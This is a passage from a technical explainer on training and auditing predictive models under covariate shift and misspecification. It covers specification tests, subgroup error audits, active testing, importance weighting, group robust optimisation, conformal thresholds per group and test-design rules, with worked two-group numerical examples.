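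The test also rejects a class that gets every average right but assumes the wrong amount of noise, and it does not show which region caused a rejection. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, explain that for many years few people used the test outside linear regression because it was unstable. The instability may come from the number of comparisons the test makes, which is 55 for a model with 10 parameters. They derived versions that make fewer comparisons, and these performed better in simulated logistic regressions.

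Another test uses the target distribution. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, fit a linear model twice, once with ordinary least squares and once with each case weighted by its density ratio. The clinic can estimate these ratios without testing anyone because it has everyone's age and blood pressure on file. If the class is correct, both fits give the same parameters, apart from chance. The line y = bx has a slope of 1.31 without weights and 2.8 with them, which shows that it is misspecified. The test needs a finite density ratio everywhere, so the clinic could not use it after testing only the two ends of the age range. The fits can also agree when the class is wrong, as happens when the training mix already matches the target.

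Recent tests do not need a rival model with a fixed formula. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, test whether a given function matches the truth on the target distribution by comparing it with a flexible weighted fit. They cap the largest weights because a few heavily weighted cases can make that fit unstable. *Spectral Regularization for Regression Specification Testing* (2026) adds unlabelled cases to a specification test. In one simulation, the test detected a small departure from the model 12% of the time with 50 unlabelled cases and 33% of the time with 800. Passing the test is weak evidence that a model class is right, because the test usually missed the small departure even with the extra cases.

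### Does a group have a high error?

Audits of groups have the same shortage of cases. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested each part of an audit on artificial patients whose data contained disparities they had built in. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and age. Their main measure was the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

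Only ill patients count towards the true positive rate, so a group of 300 patients may supply only a few dozen useful cases. For each characteristic, Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that an audit would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap}=2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n^{+}}}$$

Here n⁺ is the number of ill patients in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, set at 0.3. With 30 ill patients, as in the smallest age group, the formula gives a threshold of 0.33. The measured gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. This does not show that the model treats all ages alike, because the audit could easily have missed a gap twice as large. The formula is only a rough guide, since several other gaps were significant for all 16 diseases despite being below their own thresholds.

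The largest measured gap in true positive rate, 0.70, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The smallest of these 14 groups had about three ill patients. With three ill patients, the measured rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a large gap between the best and worst of 14 groups could arise by chance. Roy and colleagues did not test these combined groups and do not present the gaps as findings.

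To look for the cause of a gap, another part of the audit changes inputs that stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions move. It also compares how far predictions are from the labels. This procedure correctly distinguished a faulty model from bad labels in all 144 controlled cases, including those with no added disparity. Roy and colleagues then gave it the wrong inputs to change. The model was faulty in all 48 runs, but the procedure detected no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12. A hospital that trusted the result from those 12 runs would try to repair its records and leave the model alone. When both causes were present, the procedure still identified only one.

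Monitoring after deployment was also unreliable. With one alarm setting, it detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated patient populations, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a threshold chosen for one population will work for another. Because the data were simulated, Roy and colleagues could tell when the audit was wrong, but their results do not show how often real audits fail.

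Auditors also have to decide which groups to compare. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that searches for groups. For each characteristic, the algorithm compares how actual events and predicted risk are distributed across patients. If patients over 75 account for half of all deaths but only 40% of predicted deaths, the model probably understates their risk relative to other patients. If the largest such difference is statistically significant, the algorithm splits the patients at that point and repeats the search within each part.

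In simulations with 1,000 cases and no disparity, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time. When predictions were badly off for some groups, it split 94% of the time. When disparities were small, it identified the responsible characteristics only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to six models that predicted deaths among 30,510 heart-attack patients. The models performed similarly overall, but the two simplest, which used only age and a measure of heart failure, tended to have more extreme errors in particular groups. This would be expected if those two models were too simple, but the comparison does not prove that they were. Most of the groups the tree found combined three or more characteristics, such as the 5,013 patients outside the United States with slow relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. An audit by age or sex alone would not have isolated that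 group.

A search through many groups tends to pick those where chance exaggerated the error, so Neher and Wolfson checked the groups on separate patients. Most of the patterns appeared again in those patients, and excluding groups of fewer than 50 patients made the patterns more stable. The tree can't find a group that is almost absent from the data. Because it compares averages, it can also miss a group in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

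### Choosing which test cases to label

If labels are expensive, a modeller can also choose test cases adaptively. Active testing makes some cases more likely to be selected and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose four patients remain to be checked, the model is wrong about one of them, and the modeller can test only one. The true error rate is 25%. If she selects each patient with equal probability, her estimate is 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise. If the wrong prediction looks doubtful and she selects that patient with probability 1/2 instead, she gives the result a weight of 1/(4 × 1/2) = 0.5. Her estimate is then 50% half of the time and 0% otherwise, which still averages 25% but varies less.

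The same idea works for M labels from a pool of N cases. Let ℓ_m be the loss on the case selected in round m. Let r_m be the chance that a random pick from the remaining cases would have selected it, divided by the chance that the actual rule gave it. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_m\,\ell_m,\qquad V_m=1+\frac{(N-M)(r_m-1)}{N-m}$$

Under random sampling every weight V_m equals 1. Farquhar and colleagues derived these weights, known as LURE, for training as well as testing. The estimate is unbiased for error on the pool, so the pool has to match the target distribution. To measure B's error, the modeller can use a pool that contains only B.

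The best selection probability for each case is proportional to the size of its loss, which is unknown until the case is labeled. Active testing therefore uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the losses. If the surrogate wrongly predicts small losses in B, the computer seldom selects B's cases and gives them large weights when it does. The estimate is still right on average, but it can be far off in a single run.

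Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce this variation with a cheap predictor that supplies a provisional label for every case in the pool. Let ℓ̃_m be the loss calculated from the provisional label, and R̃ its average over the pool. Their estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_m\big(\ell_m-\lambda(\tilde\ell_m-\tilde R)\big)$$

The correction averages to zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased no matter how bad the provisional labels are. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 64%. A badly chosen λ increases the variance.

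Experiments on four tables of numerical data and two image collections compared the new method with random sampling, LURE and active surrogate estimation. Each experiment used 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The new method generally had the lowest median squared error, though active surrogate estimation sometimes did better with very few labels. Random sampling beat LURE on the images, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The new method's 90% confidence intervals were narrower than those of the alternatives and needed no more labels to reach their intended reliability. All of these results concern the average over a pool, and the median does not show the size of the occasional large errors.

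Active surrogate estimation uses the surrogate to predict the expected loss for every case, then averages the results without corrective weights, so the surrogate's errors carry over into the estimate. Suppose a modeller tests the line with a slope of 1.31, and her surrogate is also a line through the origin. If both learned from the same skewed data, the surrogate predicts the same outcomes as the model and the estimated error is zero. Even with unlimited balanced labels, the surrogate's slope would be 2.8 and the estimated error 11.1, while the true error is 12.9. For group A, the estimate would be 2.2, while the true error is 0.1. More labels cannot remove these errors because the surrogate has the wrong form.

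Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, address the same problem for measures such as AUROC, which compare pairs of cases. They start from predicted labels and add a weighted correction based on the true ones. The weights of the two cases in a pair are multiplied, so rarely selected cases can cause very large swings in the estimate. To limit this, they mix 30% random sampling into the selection rule. This keeps each case's weight to at most about 3.3 times its value under random sampling, and each pair's weight to at most about 11 times.

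### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it would reject everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes.

Common approximations can understate the uncertainty in estimates from small samples. The textbook formula for a confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives an interval of zero width if 20 cases contain no mistakes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated comparisons of AUROC and found that approximations of this kind were unreliable for very small groups but became more accurate from about 200 cases.

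*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors label groups with too little data to measure error reliably as unresolved, and report each group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Auditors can then collect more cases or combine similar groups, although combining groups can hide differences between them. If they suspect harm but cannot measure it, the paper recommends using evidence about how the decision is made, including which inputs the model uses.

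Evidence about how the data were collected matters most when getting a label can harm the person tested, as when a bank grants risky loans to learn who repays. An auditor who does not want to cause that harm can still examine how the bank chose its past borrowers and whether its model had any data below the old cut-off.

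## Correcting the fit after the data are in

A modeller often can't collect more data, because the patients have gone home or new labels cost too much. In the two-group example, A has x = 1, B has x = 3, the true outcome is x², and the model is the line y = bx. When B supplies 2% of the data, training gives a slope of 1.31, but a slope of 2.8 would give the lowest error on a target population that is half A and half B. To get that slope without new cases, she has to change how training uses the existing ones.

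### Weighting cases by their density ratio

Importance weighting multiplies each training case's loss by its density ratio, so cases of an under-sampled kind count for more. Shimodaira analysed it as a correction for covariate shift in 2000. With squared loss, the modeller solves

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad w(x)=\frac{d_{\text{target}}(x)}{d_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

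Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind the method. For any function g of the inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)g(x)]=\int g(x)\,\frac{d_{\text{target}}(x)}{d_{\text{train}}(x)}\,d_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(x)]$$

Weighting each training point by the target density divided by the training density cancels the training density, so the weighted average of a function g(x) over the training data has the same expected value as its average over the target. Under covariate shift, a rule's expected loss at a given x is the same in the training and target mixes, so g can be that expected loss. The weighted average loss over the training data is then an unbiased estimate of the rule's error on the target.

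In the example, the weights are about 0.51 for A and 25 for B, as they were for the test cases. Among 100 cases, 98 from A and two from B, each group has a total weight of 50. The slope is

$$b=\frac{\sum w\,x\,y}{\sum w\,x^2}=\frac{50\times1+50\times27}{50\times1+50\times9}=2.8$$

Weighting lowers the error on B from 25.7 to 0.36 but raises the error on A from 0.10 to 3.24. It gives the best line for the target, but that line still doesn't fit both groups.

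Half of the total weight now rests on two people. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{100^2}{98\times0.51^2+2\times25^2}\approx 8$$

A weighted average of these 100 cases is roughly as precise as a plain average of eight. Recording one of the two B outcomes as 0 instead of 9 would lower the slope from 2.8 to 1.45. If the modeller had drawn the 100 cases at random from a source with 2% B, there would be a 13% chance of getting no B cases. With no B cases, all the weights would be equal and the slope would be 1.

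Whether weighting is worth the added variance depends mostly on the model class. With 1,000 cases, 20 of them from B, and noise with a variance of 1, weighting the line raises the variance part of B's error from 0.008 to 0.04, which is far less than the bias it removes. The class y = bx² has no bias to remove, and weighting raises its average target error from 0.016 to 0.025. The loss can be much larger when the skew is unrelated to the outcome. If A and B had the same average outcome and the modeller only wanted to estimate that average, weighting would multiply the variance by about 13. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses this trade-off between the bias from ignoring a relevant shift and the added error from weighting for an irrelevant one. It proposes training a network to extract the features that matter for prediction, then weighting only for the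 shift that remains in those features.

A simpler compromise raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1.

| Power | Weight on A | Weight on B | Effective sample size (of 100) | Slope | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.31 | 0.10 | 25.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 5 | 64 | 2.13 | 1.27 | 6.89 |
| 1 (full weights) | 0.51 | 25 | 8 | 2.80 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

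Shimodaira proposed choosing the power with a criterion similar to the AIC, which statisticians use to compare models. Other researchers use a weighted form of cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* argues that choosing a single power ignores uncertainty about how much to correct, and averages models instead.

The modeller usually has to estimate the density ratios too, and errors in large ratios do a lot of damage. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating them. Their method needs labelled training cases and the inputs, without labels, of m people from the target. It fits a sum of two functions, f + h, to the training outcomes and penalises h on the target inputs x̃:

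$$\min_{f,h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)+h(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h(\tilde x_j)^2$$

The modeller then discards h and uses f. Suppose f is the line, h can take any value, and λ is 0.04. With unlimited data, the slope of f is 2.64. The line predicts 2.64 for A, where the true value is 1, and h adds −1.61, so their sum fits A almost exactly. Because h absorbs most of the misfit on the over-represented group, the line no longer has to fit that group closely. A smaller λ brings the slope closer to 2.8 but makes the fit more sensitive to noise.

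Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the method implicitly weights the target errors by a factor between 0 and 1. This keeps it stable even if the training data and the target do not overlap. But the factor is 0 wherever the training data are missing, so target errors there do not affect the fit. In their regression simulations, the method beat both the unweighted fit and a fit with the exact density ratios.

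### When weights cannot help

The weights are only as accurate as the modeller's estimate of the target's makeup. If she believes that B makes up 20% of the target when the true share is 50%, the slope is 2.38 and the error on B is 3.41, almost ten times the error with the correct weights. When she knows how the cases entered the data, the weights are easy to calculate. In the policing example, weighting each record by the inverse of its district's share of the visits recovers the true ratio of the crime rates. Unlike the filter that discards records, this method uses all 101.

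Reweighting also requires some training data from every part of the target population. If the clinic tested only its youngest and oldest patients, no weights will help the middle-aged ones. The same is true of applicants below a bank's old cut-off, because the bank has no repayment data for them.

The recorded outcomes must also be accurate and typical of people with the same inputs. Rotterdam could have given its 52 welfare recipients under 27 a weight of 17 each, but this would have multiplied the effect of the unusual ways investigators picked them. If a loan officer lent only to applicants who impressed her in person, weights based on the files cannot recover the repayment rate of those she rejected.

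### Weights for adaptively chosen cases

With adaptive sampling, the computer itself sets the probability of selecting each case, so there is no need to estimate it. But ordinary importance weights are still slightly wrong. Each selected patient leaves the pool of N unlabelled patients, so later rounds cannot select her again. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by adding back the losses already observed. If round m selects a case with probability q_m and its loss is ℓ_m, the quantity

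$$a_m=\frac{\ell_m}{N q_m}+\frac1N\sum_{t<m}\ell_t$$

averages to the mean loss over the whole pool. The first term estimates the contribution of the patients still in the pool, because each of them has probability q of appearing and a weight of 1/(Nq). The second term is the known contribution of those already selected.

Averaging a_m over the M rounds gives an estimator called PURE, in which early cases count for more than later ones because they reappear in every later term. The LURE weights combine the same terms so that a case's expected weight does not depend on the round that selected it. The modeller trains a model by minimising the weighted loss instead of the unweighted one, and can also use the LURE weights to test a finished model.

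These weights work only if every case has some chance of selection, so they fail with a rule that always picks the top-scoring patient. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or picking at random in a small fraction of the rounds. Suppose the clinic picks 1,000 of its 10,000 patients and does so at random 10% of the time. The roughly 100 randomly picked patients get weights between 9 and 10, and the other 900 get weights of 0.1 or less. The weighted line would come close to the best one, y = x − 1/6, but it would rely almost entirely on the 100 random tests. Spreading the probabilities more smoothly over patients makes better use of the labels.

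If a rule never selects certain patients, the estimate omits their share of the loss. The modeller still needs density ratios if the pool itself is skewed.

### Networks that fit every training case

Farquhar and colleagues found that corrective weights helped a linear regression but slightly harmed a neural network, and attributed this to overfitting. Corrective weights can also be ineffective in a large network for another reason, even when they are exactly right.

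Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights fade during training. They tested this on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found it odd that the strength of an unrelated penalty should decide how much a case's weight matters.

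The explanation lies in the loss function. For a correctly classified case with margin m (roughly, how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary), the usual logistic loss is close to e^(−m) once m is large. A weight of 25 turns this into

$$25\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-3.2)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as moving the case 3.2 units closer to the boundary. A network that already classifies every training case correctly can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its parameters, which makes all the margins grow. Once they are in the hundreds, 3.2 units make no difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this fading. For a linear classifier, gradient descent ends at the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights.

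Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replace the exponential tail with one that falls like 1/m. Since 25/m = 1/(m/25), a weight of 25 then has the same effect as dividing the margin m by 25, however large m is. In a simplified model with many more inputs than cases, they prove that the weighted classifier's error can go to zero where the widest-gap classifier's error stays above 12.5%. They achieve this with a weight of about the cube of the class ratio, so if one class has ten times as many cases as the other, the weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

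Their experiments with real networks agree with the theory. They used cat and dog photographs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, in which the smallest of four groups had 33 images. The new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the weighted standard loss. Another specialised loss did about 2 points better on the cats and dogs, but Wang and colleagues had to search widely for its settings.

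Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four at a similar rate and had largely learned them by step 70. In a simplified version that they could solve exactly, training reaches the same solution with or without weights. Weights change the order of learning, so they matter most if training stops before the network has learned the rare classes. Conversely, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that long enough training without weights can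 sometimes make up for the imbalance.

Weights also work if the modeller retrains only the last layer of a finished network, because its few parameters usually cannot fit every case. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight on the rare class that equalises the error on both classes. Let π be the rare class's share of the cases and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of cases. For normally distributed features and squared loss, the weight is

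$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

If π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this gives a weight of 4 + 3 = 7, compared with the conventional 4. If δ is 0.4 or more, no weight equalises the two errors. In their image experiments, too, smaller retraining sets needed larger weights.

Weighting has a mixed record in deep learning. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large comparison in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. The researchers argued that earlier studies had favoured reweighting because they tuned the ordinary networks too little.

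### Minimising the worst group's loss

Importance weighting aims at a known target. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead applies the worst-group criterion to the training data. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{g}\frac{\lambda_g}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

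where θ stands for the model's parameters, n_g for the number of cases from group g, and the weights λ_g are non-negative and add up to one. A common algorithm starts with equal weights and updates the model. At regular intervals, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), for a small constant η, and rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. Groups with a high loss gain weight.

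The next table applies this to the line with η = 0.2, refitting the slope completely in each round.

| Round | Weight on B | Slope | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.80 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.67 | 2.79 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 28% | 2.56 | 2.43 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 26% | 2.51 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Limit | 25% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

B's 2% share of the data does not matter here, because the algorithm averages the loss within each group. If B's cases were few and noisy, though, the algorithm's estimate of B's loss would be unreliable. The modeller also needs to know each training case's group, but not the groups of the people she later uses the model for.

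When a network fits every training case, all the group losses approach zero, and group DRO has the same problem as importance weighting. It usually needs a strong penalty on the parameters or early stopping, and with those it can help a lot. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) retrained a whole image network on the Waterbirds photographs. Accuracy on the worst group was 52% with ordinary training, 74% with group DRO and 47% with simple reweighting. On CelebA, the corresponding accuracies were 40%, 47% and 36%.

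Privacy-preserving training caps each case's influence on the model, which can cancel the extra weight given to a small group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead draw more cases from groups with high losses and adjust the cap for each group. They report much higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, without lowering average accuracy.

Rolf and colleagues compared importance weighting and group DRO with changing how much data comes from each group. Both methods helped when a group had a much smaller share of the data than of the population, but less than a better allocation would have. They also prove that if the group weights are far from inversely proportional to the spread of the losses within each group, some other combination of weights and allocation estimates the same quantity more precisely. If the losses vary equally in A and B, it is better to draw 500 cases from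 each group than to give 20 B cases a weight of 25, because no algorithm can make 20 cases as informative as 500.

### Comparing rules only where they disagree

If the modeller doesn't know the target at all, she cannot calculate density ratios. Disagreement-based regression, the method of Amortila and colleagues, needs only the training data and still avoids misspecification amplification.

In the earlier construction, training picked a rule that was terrible in a rare region because it was slightly better everywhere else. Amortila and colleagues therefore compare two rules, f and g, only on the cases where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ:

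$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{g\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big]$$

For each candidate f, the method finds the rival g that beats it by the largest margin, measured as f's loss minus g's on the cases where the two disagree. It then picks the candidate for which this largest margin is smallest. Subtracting the rival's loss matters because each pair is compared on different cases, some of which may be noisier than others.

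In that construction, the true average is 0.5 everywhere. f̄ always predicts 0.6, while f_bad predicts 0.99 in a strip with 4% of the training cases and 0.5 elsewhere. With τ set at 0.3, three times f̄'s error of 0.1, the cases outside the strip drop out of the comparison because the two predictions differ by only 0.1 there. This removes the small advantage that gave f_bad the lower overall error. Inside the strip, the predictions differ by 0.39, and those cases add 0.04 × (0.49² − 0.1²) ≈ 0.009 more to f_bad's mean squared error than to f̄'s. No rival beats f̄, so the method chooses f̄.

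Amortila and colleagues prove that if some rule in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere and τ = 3ε, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{target}}(\hat f)\le 17\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(\frac{C\log|F|}{n}\right)$$

The largest density ratio C now affects only the term that shrinks with more data. The factor of 17 arises because errors smaller than τ + ε = 4ε, which the method does not control, can contribute up to 16ε², and larger errors add at most another ε² plus the shrinking term. The bound for ordinary least squares is Cε², so the new bound is lower only when C exceeds 17. The actual error may be well below either bound. In the construction, it is ε².

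The method also improves the two-group line without any information about the target. No slope comes closer than ε = 1.5 to the truth for both groups, so τ is 4.5. With unlimited data and a fine grid of slopes from −2 to 6, all slopes between 2.25 and about 3.56 tie under the method's criterion. The average target error is at most 4.7, compared with 12.9 for ordinary training. Importance weights give 1.8, but they require knowing the target.

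The theorem covers only a finite set of rules, and even a line with one adjustable slope gives infinitely many. The modeller must also know ε or an upper bound on it, although an appendix gives a way to choose τ from the data. The largest difficulty is computation. With 1,000 candidate rules there are about a million ordered pairs to compare, and the usual gradient-based training doesn't work because cases drop in and out of the sum abruptly as a rule changes. Amortila and colleagues describe the method as apparently intractable in its present form, and leave a more efficient version and practical tests for future work.

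### Changing the model

All of these methods keep the wrong model class and pick a better member of it, but the class itself can also be changed. Fitting y = ax + cx² to 1,000 cases, 20 of them from B, with a noise variance of 1, gives an avoidable error of 0.05 on B and 0.001 on A. The weighted line's avoidable errors are 0.40 on B and over 3 on A. The quadratic fit no longer has to compromise between the groups, so there is nothing for weights to adjust.

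The amount of extra data needed grows with the number of inputs. A linear formula in ten inputs has 11 parameters, while one that also includes every square and product has 66. Twenty cases from a small group cannot determine 66 parameters, so the modeller must hope that the larger group's cases determine most of them. She also needs cases at the right input values. If all the cases are at x = 1, every curve with a + c = 1 fits perfectly, so the prediction for B could be any number.

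She could instead keep the line and give each group its own slope, 1 for A and 3 for B. This works in the example because everyone in a group has the same x. But suppose the model has ten coefficients, the inputs are normally distributed and the small group has 20 cases out of 1,000. Estimating the coefficients from those 20 cases adds an error of about 1.1 times the noise variance, while estimating them from all 1,000 adds about 1% of the noise variance. A separate model therefore predicts better for the small group only if the difference between the groups' relationships adds more error than that to the shared model. Sharing most coefficients and letting only a few vary by group often adds much less estimation error.

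Richer models are also harder to explain. A doctor can tell a patient how much each extra year of age adds to her predicted risk if the model is linear, but not if 66 terms interact. Separate models for each group may stay simple, but their users must justify giving different predictions to people who have the same records and differ only in their group, and the law sometimes forbids doing so.

Generalised Bayesian inference keeps the wrong class and changes how strongly the data count. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability of the data under the model. The generalised version replaces the latter with a loss of the modeller's choice and a constant η, which sets how fast the data override the prior:

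$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})\propto p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\Big)$$

With the negative log likelihood as the loss and η = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. A smaller η widens the posterior, much as assuming more noise does. For the line with 1,000 skewed cases and no strong prior, the ordinary 95% interval for the slope is 1.25 to 1.37. With η = 0.1 it widens to 1.13 to 1.49, still far from 2.8, because η changes the interval's width but not its centre.

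Changing the loss can raise or lower the value the slope is centred on. Density-ratio weights in the loss would centre it on 2.8. Absolute error, which is popular because it limits the influence of outliers, would centre it on 1, since B's few cases look like outliers. B's prediction would then be 3 and its squared error 36, worse than the 25.7 from ordinary least squares. A loss that protects a model against faulty measurements can therefore also remove the influence of a small group whose measurements are correct.

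### A separate threshold for each group

A modeller who cannot make predictions accurate for everyone can at least report their uncertainty honestly. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible labels. The modeller takes labelled cases kept out of training, scores how badly each true label fits the model's prediction, and finds the threshold below which 90% of the scores fall. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is within the threshold, so it includes the true label about 90% of the time.

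The 90% coverage is an average over everyone. With the slope of 1.31 and no noise, the line misses by 0.31 for A and by 5.07 for B. If 98% of the held-out cases come from A, the threshold is 0.31, and the intervals contain the true outcome for everyone in A and nobody in B. Setting the threshold separately for each group gives B an interval of 3.93 ± 5.07, which contains the true outcome of 9.

Octadion and colleagues compared this remedy with methods that train a network to do better on its worst group. They tested each of five training methods with both ways of setting thresholds on Waterbirds and CelebA, using four pretrained networks. In one setting, an ordinary model's prediction sets contained the right answer for 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group, waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds raised that group's coverage to 85% without retraining. Worst-group coverage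 differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds bring each group's coverage close to 90% almost by construction, as Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, so the informative result is how badly the shared threshold failed and how much that depended on training. Separate thresholds also don't make the model more accurate. Its predictions stay the same, and the sets grow to make up for its errors. For waterbirds on land, the average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels out of a possible two, and a set with both labels doesn't help identify the bird. Better training did raise worst-group accuracy, and it tended to make the sets smaller.

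Each group also needs its own held-out cases, at least nine for a 90% guarantee, and the modeller must know or predict each new person's group. Using predicted groups instead of true ones changed worst-group coverage by at most 2 percentage points in 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method. But predicting someone's sex or ethnicity carries risks, and Octadion and colleagues advise against it when the prediction would affect what happens to that person. They also cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using prediction sets. Of the rules tested, equal coverage produced the largest gap in outcomes between groups, because it gave some groups larger, less useful sets.

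## Sampling rules that allow for a wrong model

A modeller who can still choose which cases to label can prevent some of the error that weights would otherwise have to correct. When the clinic fitted a straight line to the curve y = x², with ages spread evenly from 0 to 1, choosing tests by expected information gain put them all at the two ends of the range. This produced the line y = x instead of the best line, y = x − 1/6. Several selection rules are designed to bring the fitted line closer to the best one without knowing the true curve or using anyone's group membership.

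### Balancing bias against variance

Statisticians studied the problem long before machine learning took it up. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who fits a straight line over a range from −1 to 1 when the truth is a quadratic curve. Her line misses the truth partly because the observations contain noise (variance error) and partly because a line cannot bend (bias error). Let c be the average squared distance of the tested points from the centre of the range. If she places her N tests symmetrically, the average squared error, in units of σ²/N, is

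$$J=1+\frac{1}{3c}+\alpha^2\left[\left(c-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac{4}{45}\right],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta\sqrt N}{\sigma}$$

where β is the curvature and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The variance error, 1 + 1/(3c), falls as the tests move outwards. The bias error is lowest at c = 1/3, which corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of 0.58 from the centre. When the two errors are equally large, the best distance is 0.62. Even when the variance error is four times the bias error, it is only 0.72. Box and Draper suggested that if an experimenter had to simplify, it might be "better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias".

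On this scale the clinic's curve has a curvature of 1/4, and the noise variance is 0.25 as before. The table shows the average squared error if the clinic splits its tests equally between two ages.

| Ages tested | Distance from the centre | Error with 10 tests | Error with 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| 0.13 and 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 0.21 and 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

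With 10 tests, some extra spread in the design is worth the bias it adds, but with 1,000, noise hardly matters and the best design is almost the one that minimizes bias alone. Guarding against a wrong model therefore becomes more important as the number of tests grows.

Tests at 0.21 and 0.79 lead to exactly the best line, because the best line crosses the curve at those two ages. But they cannot reveal that the line is wrong, since a line can always pass through two averages. Box and Draper also wanted a design to expose a bad model, which requires tests at three or more points. An even spread over the whole range has the same distance of 0.58, and its tests in the middle would reveal the curve. Box and Draper proved that an even spread minimises bias if the truth could be a polynomial of any degree. They thought it unrealistic to assume so little about the truth, because most relationships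 are fairly smooth.

### Mixing in random tests

A clinic that wants to keep using its information score to choose tests can still choose a share s of them at random. If the random tests come from the target distribution, every kind of patient appears in the training data at no less than s times the target frequency, so the largest density ratio is at most 1/s. A random share of 10% lowers the largest ratio from infinity to at most 10. The next table shows the line fitted with unlimited data and no weights.

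| Random share | Largest density ratio | Fitted line | Error |
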